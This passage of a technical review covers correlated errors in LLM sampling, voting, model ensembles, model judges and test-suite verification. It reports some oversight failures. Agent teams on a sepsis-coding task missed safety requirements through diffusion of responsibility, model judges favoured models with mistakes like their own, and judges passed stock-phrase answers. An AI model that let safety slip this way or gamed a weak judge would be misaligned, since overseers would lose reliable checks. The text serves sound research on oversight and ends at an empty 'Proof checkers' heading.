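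Computer programs have no such standard form, so Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each program passed and compared the results. For open-ended text, they used a model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the lists were. These distances give the variance but not the bias, because there is no single correct text to compare the answers with.

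Researchers can also group text answers by meaning. *Semantic entropy* measures how evenly the samples are spread over these groups, and a high value suggests the model is unsure. It fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* describes a test by Hexiang Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 samples per question and used semantic entropy to tell wrong answers from right ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the measure scored 0.88 for errors that varied between samples but 0.46 for errors that all the samples shared.

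A language model can also act as an unreliable voter by reading all the samples and choosing the most consistent answer, as in Loo's experiments. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly when Loo used more than 15 samples. Loo suggests that the extra samples added noise, but the model that compared them may also have made more mistakes because it had more text to read.

### A reported collapse under voting

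In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) report a much larger loss from voting. They asked models to check worked solutions to simple equations, and some of the solutions contained errors. On solutions that took unusual routes, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was 76.30 per cent accurate at judging whether the final answer was right, but a vote of seven samples was only 32.04 per cent accurate. The researchers conclude that voting can reinforce a wrong rule.

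Voting can do that, but it cannot explain a fall this large. A large vote on yes-or-no questions does worst when the model is always right on some questions and right slightly less than half the time on the rest. If single samples are right 76.3 per cent of the time on average, the second group can include at most 47 per cent of the questions, so the vote is right on at least 53 per cent. With only seven samples, the vote is right at least about 70 per cent of the time.

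The samples in the vote must therefore have been less accurate than the single answers. By the same calculation, they were right at most about 46 per cent of the time. However, the single answers used deterministic decoding, which involves no random choice of tokens, while the vote used samples at temperature 0.3. Malformed replies also counted as wrong, and the paper doesn't say how common they were in each case.

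The voted answers also contradict each other. For solutions with no errors, voting identified no invalid step 96 per cent of the time but classified the solution as valid only 19 per cent of the time. The comparison doesn't show the effect of voting because it lacks the accuracy of single samples at temperature 0.3.

### Varying the temperature and the prompt

Raising the temperature lowers ρ but doesn't necessarily make a vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of a Qwen model from 0.2 to 1.0, the 30 samples more often included a right answer, but the accuracy of the vote stayed the same. The added variety was mostly scattered wrong answers. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also found that temperature rarely changed the result of a vote. In their terms, temperature changes how bewildering a question is but not how deceptive it is.

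Ferreira's arithmetic experiment had a similar result, although ρ fell from about 0.82 at temperature 0.3 to 0.37 at 1.3. At 1.3, a single sample was right 47 per cent of the time and a large vote 63 per cent. The vote gained a lot because the high temperature had made single samples worse; before Ferreira varied the temperature, a single sample got about 65 per cent of these problems right.

Different prompts could help more, since they can change which answer is most common. If each sample uses a prompt chosen at random from a set, the vote converges to the most common answer across the set. This corrects an error only if enough of the prompts avoid it, or if different prompts lead to different wrong answers.

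The students whose data Ding analysed wrote their own prompts, but many errors appeared regardless of the wording. For 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 on the question found that at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed on an answer and at most 30 per cent of the samples were right. On average, two or three students tested each question. When Ding shuffled the answer options, majority accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, which suggests that some of the agreement depended on the order of the options.

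Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped more than rewording. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised single-sample accuracy on GPQA by 6.7 percentage points. Among answers on which at least 80 per cent of the samples agreed, the share of wrong answers fell from 39 to 28 per cent.

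## Measurements of errors shared by different language models

If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more samples from that model cannot correct it. Another model's most common answer may be different, so a vote among several models might correct the error. As in Littlewood and Miller's theory of program versions, this works best if the questions that are hard for one model tend to be easy for another.

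Most language models learn from text on the same web, use variants of one architecture, the transformer, and go through similar stages of training. Their training data still differ in part, as do their designs and the human feedback they receive. Some companies also train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called *distillation*, which can copy mistakes along with abilities. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models from 20 providers and found little variety among them. They suspect the cause is convergence in training data, architectures and training methods, and possibly distillation.

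### What a correlated vote is worth

Suppose N models each err with probability p, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The share of the models that are wrong on a question then has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

If the errors were independent, ρ would be 0 and the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. The share of wrong answers in the correlated group therefore varies as much as it would in an independent group of size

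N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is called the effective number of votes. Nine models with ρ = 0.5 have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 effective votes, and a thousand would still have fewer than two. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula, which comes from survey statistics, on nine models acting as judges and got 2.18.

As with samples from one model, this number alone doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. It describes how much the share of wrong answers varies, but the majority is wrong only when that share exceeds one half. Suppose two pools of nine models answer questions with two options. In the first pool, the models all give the same answer on a random half of the questions and err independently on the other half. In the second, a third of the questions are hard, and each model independently gets those wrong with probability 0.6 and gets the rest right.

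| | Act as one model on half the questions | All errors on a hard third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One model is wrong | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Error correlation ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Effective votes | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Majority of nine is wrong | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| All nine are wrong | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Voting nearly halves the error rate in one pool and raises it in the other. The last row matters if a better method than voting is available. A perfect verifier could reach 99.7 per cent accuracy with the pool where voting raises the error rate, but only 90 per cent with the other.

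### How often two wrong models agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. It covers more than 350 models, mostly using answers to multiple-choice questions that two public leaderboards had already collected. For each pair of models, it measures how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong. This excludes questions both got right, since two good models agree on most questions simply because both are correct.

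| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Two wrong answers match | 42% | 60% |
| Match expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Added if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both share a base architecture | 7.6 points | not available |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

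The last three rows come from a regression, so each gives the estimated effect of one characteristic with the others held fixed. On Helm, the effect of accuracy was about six times that of having the same developer. Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the agreement, and choosing the best model from each company may restore some of it.

Models from different companies can also be almost the same, so pairing them can add little variety. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

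### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote can fail even when several models are right, so some systems use other ways of choosing an answer. A *router* picks one model for each question, and a *cascade* starts with a cheap model and passes the question to a stronger one if the cheap model seems unsure. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out a limit on all of them. Let β be the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model in the pool is wrong. Any method that returns one of the models' answers must be wrong on those questions, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β. (A method that writes a new answer from parts of the old ones can escape this limit.)

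Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, which gives a β of 0.052 and an accuracy ceiling of 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent. With only 17 problems that every model got wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for β is wide, from 0.030 to 0.081.

Chen then tested whether the models' pairwise correlations would have predicted this rate. In the prediction, each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and is wrong if the score is too low. The correlations between the scores are chosen to match, as closely as possible, how often each pair of models fails together. This gave a β of about 0.023, less than half the measured rate. A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs was exact for two models by construction, but for all 67 together the measured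 rate was about 2.5 times the prediction.

A few questions that every model gets wrong would explain why the gap grows. If every model fails on a share π of the questions and the models err independently on the rest, β falls towards π as the pool grows, but never below it. The beta-factor model used in reliability engineering has the same kind of lower limit. In Chen's predictive model, β keeps falling towards zero.

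Pairwise figures cannot reveal β in any case, as Chen shows with three models that are each wrong half the time:

| | Pattern A | Pattern B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model wrong | 1/4 of questions | never |
| Exactly one wrong | never | 3/4 of questions |
| Exactly two wrong | 3/4 of questions | never |
| All three wrong | never | 1/4 of questions |
| Any given pair wrong together | 1/4 of questions | 1/4 of questions |

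If the models take turns equally, every pair in both patterns appears independent, with ρ = 0 and three effective votes. But β is 0 in pattern A and 1/4 in pattern B, and the majority is wrong on three quarters of the questions in A and one quarter in B. The only way to find β is to grade all the models on the same questions and count.

The value of 0.052 probably doesn't apply to the strongest systems. Chen left out the models' "thinking" variants, which reason at length before answering. In Loo's experiment on the full set of 500 problems, a vote among fifteen samples of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, was wrong on only two. Unless the two studies graded answers very differently, the vote was right on at least 15 of the 17 problems that no model in Chen's pool solved.

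Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent of them, and a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

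The 15 models scored 74.6 per cent on average, and their majority vote beat 11 of them. The researchers conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models had made independent errors, voting would have reached about 98 per cent at the same average score, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain. Similar answers were associated more with similar ability than with a shared developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

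### How tests distort the measurements

Multiple-choice questions can make models look more alike than they are. Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33 per cent assumes that all three wrong options are equally attractive. Suppose one wrong option attracts 80 per cent of the mistakes and the other two 10 per cent each. Two models that err independently would then choose the same wrong answer 66 per cent of the time when both are wrong, more than the 60 per cent observed on Helm. An option might attract mistakes because it would mislead any reader or because the models learned from the same texts, and the agreement rate doesn't distinguish these explanations. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the right one, so more accurate models may choose them more often.

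The same format makes the all-wrong rate look smaller, because a model can be right by luck. If 15 models all guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. The 98.4 per cent in the Colombian study is therefore no evidence that the right answer was in the pool for any reason other than chance.

Chen tested the effect of format with questions from GPQA Diamond. In multiple-choice form, each of 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options and asked 18 models to answer in their own words. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7 per cent, although each of those 79 had been answered correctly by at least one model in multiple-choice form. Five language models graded the free answers, and an answer counted as correct if a majority accepted it. The all-wrong rate would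 have been 3.8 per cent if acceptance by one grader had been enough, and 24.1 per cent if all five had been required to accept the answer.

Errors in the answer key are another source of false agreement, because every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports that test makers often copy such errors into later tests. Land's method uses the pattern of models' answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81 per cent had a wrong or debatable key, compared with 3 per cent of the others.

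Wrong answer keys distort the measured error correlation most for accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong for 2 per cent of the questions, the grader marks every model wrong on those, and the models' real errors on the rest are independent. Models with a true error rate of 30 per cent then appear to have an error correlation of 0.04, while models with a true error rate of 2 per cent appear to have one of 0.49. Wrong answer keys could therefore produce part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found.

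Problems with a test can also make every model get a question wrong. In the Colombian study, all 15 models missed the same five questions. One was about a government resolution that the researchers had not given the models, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine. The right answer to the other two was "both" or "none", which the models tended to avoid in favour of a specific option. Only these two look like mistakes that the models really shared. Grading programs can also introduce errors. Chen's first program misread long answers and mismeasured one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so Chen regraded everything.

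### Choosing models that differ

If models made independent errors, the best pool of a given size would simply contain the most accurate ones. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for questions with two answers, and show that correlation changes the choice. With the same kind of hidden scores that Chen used, and equal correlation r between them, the error rate of even the best possible rule for combining answers approaches

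Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r)

as the pool grows, where a is each model's accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a = 0.8 and r = 0.5, this is about 12 per cent. An accurate model that repeats the others' mistakes may therefore add less than a weaker one with different mistakes. Their selection method adds whichever model contributes the most new information about the right answer, and it beat picking the most accurate models on two sets of exam questions and one of film reviews.

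Combining different models can also reduce accuracy, because weak models can outvote a strong one. Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models. On a hard test, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen instead chose three different models of similar accuracy, their error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for samples from the single best model. Combining the three models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three samples from the best one. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

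Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose varied pools of models without an answer key. They gave each model the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so a large gain from compressing the responses together suggests that the two models build their text in similar ways. They adjusted this measure for length and character frequency, used it to pick five-model pools, and tested those pools on ten unrelated benchmarks.

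The 200 most varied pools gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate pools chosen at random. That is only about a tenth fewer (the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is 0.35 to 2.17 wrong answers per 100). Right answers rose by less, from 71.6 to 72.4 per 100, because part of the reduction in wrong answers came from votes that no longer reached a majority. This is the best evidence that selecting for variety helps, since the pools were equally accurate and the selection used none of the test questions.

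Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation often achieves so little. If two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each err 20 per cent of the time and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36, both err together 9.8 per cent of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 17 per cent lowers it to 8.0 per cent.

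One experiment used classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with the first type but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with the second.

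Weighting models' votes can improve accuracy more than selecting which models vote. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, combined nine small models whose plain majority was right about 63 per cent of the time, far below the best member's 75.0 per cent. They replaced each model's single answer with the probabilities it gave to all the options, and weighted each model by its reliability, which they estimated without an answer key from how the models agreed and disagreed. This raised accuracy to 76.9 per cent, 2.0 points above the best member (interval 0.5 to 3.6). However, the estimate assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. A group of models with the same misconceptions would agree often and so receive too much weight.

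### Agents that share evidence or divide the work

Models in a vote usually answer separately, whereas agents often work from the same documents, exchange messages or divide a task. Each of these can create new dependence between their errors.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate the effect of shared evidence for nine agents voting yes or no. If each agent errs independently 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 1.96 per cent of cases. If all nine rely on the same misleading evidence in one case in ten, and each agent's error rate rises to 80 per cent in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57 per cent of all cases. If the misleading evidence raises the error rate to 90 per cent, 24 per cent of unanimous decisions are wrong, compared with about 12 per cent of all decisions. Using nine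 different models would not help if all nine read the same false document.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens when agents divide a task. In one experiment, a manager agent divided the work of writing a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a limit on the average cost per patient, but no program could meet both. The researchers compared the team's program with one written by a single agent using the same model.

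The teams sacrificed more safety than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 points for Opus 4.1 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

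The researchers looked for the cause by having a language model read the agents' transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap on the sepsis task, though they explained the news results less well.

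All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model and each wrote a different part of the program, so the experiment did not test voting or teams that mix models. Its results do challenge the theorems' shared assumption that a component, such as one of von Neumann's gates, fails with the same probability wherever the designer puts it. An agent that would have caught a fault when working alone may miss it in a team.

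A group chat helped with some models but not others, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. The most effective change was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to edit any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

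## Tests of the judges, test suites and proof checkers that select an answer

A verifier accepts or rejects each answer separately, so it can recover a right answer that only one or two samples give, which a vote cannot do. But judging answers is harder than counting them. A short program can count identical answers without any knowledge of the subject, and its mistakes are mostly about form. If it counts 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, for example, it splits the right votes and a wrong answer may win. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of widely used programs that compare mathematical answers. Depending on the configuration, the programs recognised between 54 and 95 per cent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the original. Better software can fix such mistakes, but a judge's mistakes are harder to fix, because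 judging requires knowledge of which answer is right, and the samples differed on exactly that.

### Coverage and selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. This is the share that repeated sampling would solve with a perfect verifier. If each sample answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that at least one of N samples is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. On 128 competition problems from the MATH set, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 samples to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9 per cent with one attempt per bug and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt.

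Coverage is useful only with a way to select the right answer. A program that prints every whole number from 0 to 999 has perfect coverage on any exam whose answers lie in that range. The software bugs came with tests that could select an answer, but the MATH problems did not. For those, Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a *reward model* (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the best result only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. So on more than half the problems, the samples included a right answer but the best method failed to pick it.

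Few of the right answers seem to have been lucky guesses, so a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect. The researchers read 105 solutions to easier school problems, all with correct final answers, and found sound reasoning in over 90 per cent of them.

Coverage also grows more slowly than a model's average score suggests. Iyengar (2026) reanalysed the Llama samples in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. The model solved MATH problems 27 per cent of the time on average, which would give 96 per cent coverage with ten samples if every problem were equally hard. Actual coverage was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

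### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.1, and a verifier passes every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 samples, about 100 right ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right with probability 100/145, or 69 per cent. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one passes, but doesn't change this probability, because right and wrong passes increase in the same proportion.

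In general, let the verifier pass a share τ of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. A sample then passes with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that choosing at random among the samples that pass gives a right answer with probability

(τp/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the limit, and the second approaches 1 as N grows. For the example:

| Samples | At least one is right | Selected answer is right | Selected answer is wrong |
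| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.546 | 0.246 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.660 | 0.297 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.689 | 0.310 |

The same limit is easier to work with as odds. Before the check, the odds that a sample is right are 1 to 9. The verifier has a *likelihood ratio* of 20, meaning that it is 20 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 20 to 9, or 69 per cent again. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) builds a theory of verification on this rule, a form of Bayes' theorem. A second check of the same quality raises the odds to 400 to 9, or 98 per cent, and a third raises the probability to 99.9 per cent. The number of checks needed grows only with the logarithm of the target odds, and the method works with any likelihood ratio above 1.

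Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the checks err independently, meaning that wrong answers that pass the first check are no more likely than other wrong answers to pass the second. If the second check is the same test suite run again, every wrong answer that passed the first time passes again, so the second likelihood ratio is 1 and the accepted answer is still right only 69 per cent of the time. Partly different checks give a result between these two cases. If 1 per cent of wrong answers would pass every available check, no number of checks can make an accepted answer more than 92 per cent likely to be right.

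### Accepted answers to hard questions

The limit depends on p, the probability that a sample is right, so it differs from question to question. With the same verifier, an accepted answer is right 99 per cent of the time when p is 0.8, but only 17 per cent of the time when p is 0.01. Resampling is most tempting when p is low, which is also when an accepted answer is least trustworthy.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an early study of test suites as verifiers. It used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and much larger suites written by other researchers were used to check whether the passing programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the larger suites more often than those from stronger models. In many cases,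 a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm from wrong answers against the benefit of correct ones. If a faulty program that passes does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the comparison, even when attempts cost nothing. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero. Later passes are less reliable because the easy tasks drop out after a few attempts, leaving mostly hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be faulty. This happens even though attempts are independent, so the hundredth attempt at any one task is as good as the first.

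The larger test suites are sometimes wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report that inspectors found only about half of the MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed an extended set to be wrong. The measured gap may therefore be too large, though this doesn't affect the argument for a limit.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result, that the longer a search takes to find an answer that passes, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. If a verifier passes every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones, about 1 per cent of accepted answers are wrong when half of all samples pass, and about half are wrong when only one sample in fifty passes. Human experts also re-examined accepted answers for the paper, and the share they found wrong rose with the number of attempts. Model judges that re-examined the answers underestimated that share.

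Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming tasks that a wrong answer from a stronger model is more likely to pass. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted answers are wrong more often, because weaker models make more mistakes. Suppose every right answer passes. A strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of its mistakes pass, while a weak one is right 30 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of its mistakes pass. Accepted answers are then right 97 per cent of the time for the strong model and 81 per cent for the weak one.

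Iyengar estimated the quantities in the formula from a small set of problems with known answers, then used those estimates to choose how to divide the budget for new problems between samples and checks. The result was within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division, whereas every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

### Language models as judges

Many tasks have no tests, so developers ask a language model whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi found that such judges tend to accept too many answers, with exceptions. In one study, a model judge passed 33.6 per cent of wrong answers to MATH-500 problems and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. In another, a reward model called AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

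The reward model rejects two in five correct answers, so it would be a poor way to grade an exam. It is much better suited to selecting among samples, because another sample can replace a rejected correct answer. If one sample in ten is correct, an answer that passes the first judge is correct 22 per cent of the time, and an answer that passes the reward model is correct 77 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough because the second study made its wrong answers by corrupting correct ones, which may have made them easier to spot.

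Some judges accept even answers that consist only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. According to the survey, such answers passed 80.6 per cent of the time on average when a Llama model was the judge, and 6.0 per cent with OpenAI's o1.

A judge's mistakes also depend on whose answers it reads. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) put the same 8,707 exam questions to many models in multiple-choice and free-text form. The multiple-choice answers measured each model's accuracy and how far its mistakes overlapped with each judge's. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the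 Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51 against 41 per cent).

Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves even when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. This is probably because a judge without an answer key compares an answer with the one it would have given, so it passes mistakes that it would have made itself. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, and in this study too, better models made more similar mistakes.

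A judge that reads several answers and picks one isn't always better than a majority vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, using four systems of cooperating agents built on small models. Averaged over four sets of questions, the judge scored between 1.1 points below majority vote and 0.1 above it.

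Yang and colleagues' own method made the judge's task easier. It splits each written solution into steps, merges the steps that several agents share, and finds where the solutions diverge. The judge then compares only the next few steps on each branch. They also trained the judge on examples in which the more popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would rely less on popularity. The method beat the majority vote by about 3 points. It also found the right answer in 65 per cent of the school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right.

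### Panels of judges

Adding judges should help if their mistakes differ. Kohli compared a panel of nine judges, equivalent to about two independent votes, with its best member. The judges answered questions about how short texts relate, such as whether one sentence contradicts another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. On three sets of questions, the panel scored 72.0, 77.7 and 88.7 per cent, while the best single judge scored 71.8, 84.2 and 91.2 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent on the first set.

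When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02 per cent. Asking the judges to reason before voting made their errors more alike. Weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights.

People disagreed about many of these questions, so some of the judges' errors may be defensible readings. But that can't explain the whole result, because the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers.

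Mathematics also has definite answers, yet judges still tend to accept the same wrong ones. Iyengar found that a third of wrong MATH-500 answers convinced at least six of eight model judges. When judges share mistakes like this, a larger panel can do worse than one judge. Suppose half the candidate answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90 per cent of the time. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts these 60 per cent of the time but never accepts the other wrong answers. An answer that one judge accepts is right 82 per cent of the time. The majority of a very large panel accepts every right answer but also every deceptive one, so only 75 per cent of the answers it accepts are right. A panel does worse in this way whenever voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. Real judges met that condition on MATH-500 but not on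 GPQA, the graduate-level science test.

In this example, a stricter rule works better. If three judges must all accept, an accepted answer is right 91 per cent of the time, though the panel then rejects 27 per cent of right answers.

Unanimity can also mislead if the judges' errors are more correlated on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose five judges each accept right answers 80 per cent of the time, independently, but on wrong answers they always agree, all accepting 25 per cent of the time and all rejecting otherwise. All five then accept a right answer with probability 0.33 and a wrong one with probability 0.25, so unanimous acceptance is only weak evidence that an answer is right. A four-to-one verdict would prove the answer right, because these judges never split on a wrong one.

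Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the correlations on good and bad items separately. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims matched their evidence, whether worked solutions and programs were correct, and whether answers repeated common misconceptions. For open models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. The extreme case above therefore isn't typical, although the two correlations differed more for individual pairs of models. Like Chen's, these correlations are between hidden scores, and they run higher than correlations between the votes themselves. For repeated samples from one judge, the median correlation was 1.00, and voting among three samples was hardly better than using one.

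The researchers then used half the items to choose how many approvals each panel should require, and tested the choice on the other half. Compared with a simple majority, choosing the number according to the severity of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections reduced total errors, weighted by severity, by 13 per cent, even when the calculation assumed independent judges. Including the measured correlations increased the reduction to 16 per cent, so most of the gain did not require measuring correlation.

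### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones. It passes a faulty program if no test reaches the fault, and it rejects a correct program if the tests require something the task didn't specify. Developers of coding models have found both problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. The model is given the report or request and the code, and its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests, most of which were written for the original human fix.

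OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, usually in the tests. Some tests were too narrow. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Others were too wide, such as a set that covered three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

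The 59.4 per cent applies to the hard problems in the audit. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, a minimum because nobody audited the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and cites Epoch's earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors.

An audit of problems that models fail will mostly find tests that reject correct work, since tests that accept faulty work are more likely to be among the problems that look solved. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined changes that had passed, by generating new tests on which a model's change and the human fix behaved differently. From a manual check of a sample, it estimated that 11.0 per cent of the passing changes were wrong, which inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average. Half of the wrong changes identified in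 the manual check would have passed every test the projects' developers had written.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks was that the tests let incomplete work pass, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 per cent.

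When someone resamples until the tests pass, a test that wrongly rejects some correct programs only increases the number of attempts needed. But if it rejects nearly all of them, the search continues until an unusual program passes. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes, so the tests had selected for memory of the original fix.

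Some tests pass a program on one run and fail it on another. Brown and colleagues found such *flaky* tests in 11.3 per cent of SWE-bench Lite problems, and some of them occasionally rejected the human-written fix. Repeating the check does help with flaky tests, because the error varies between runs.

Many real tasks come without tests, so a model has to write them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9 per cent of model-written tests for bug fixes were defective and rejected the known correct fix. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, a misreading of the task can affect both, just as a flaw in a shared specification can affect every team's program in N-version programming.

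### Proof checkers

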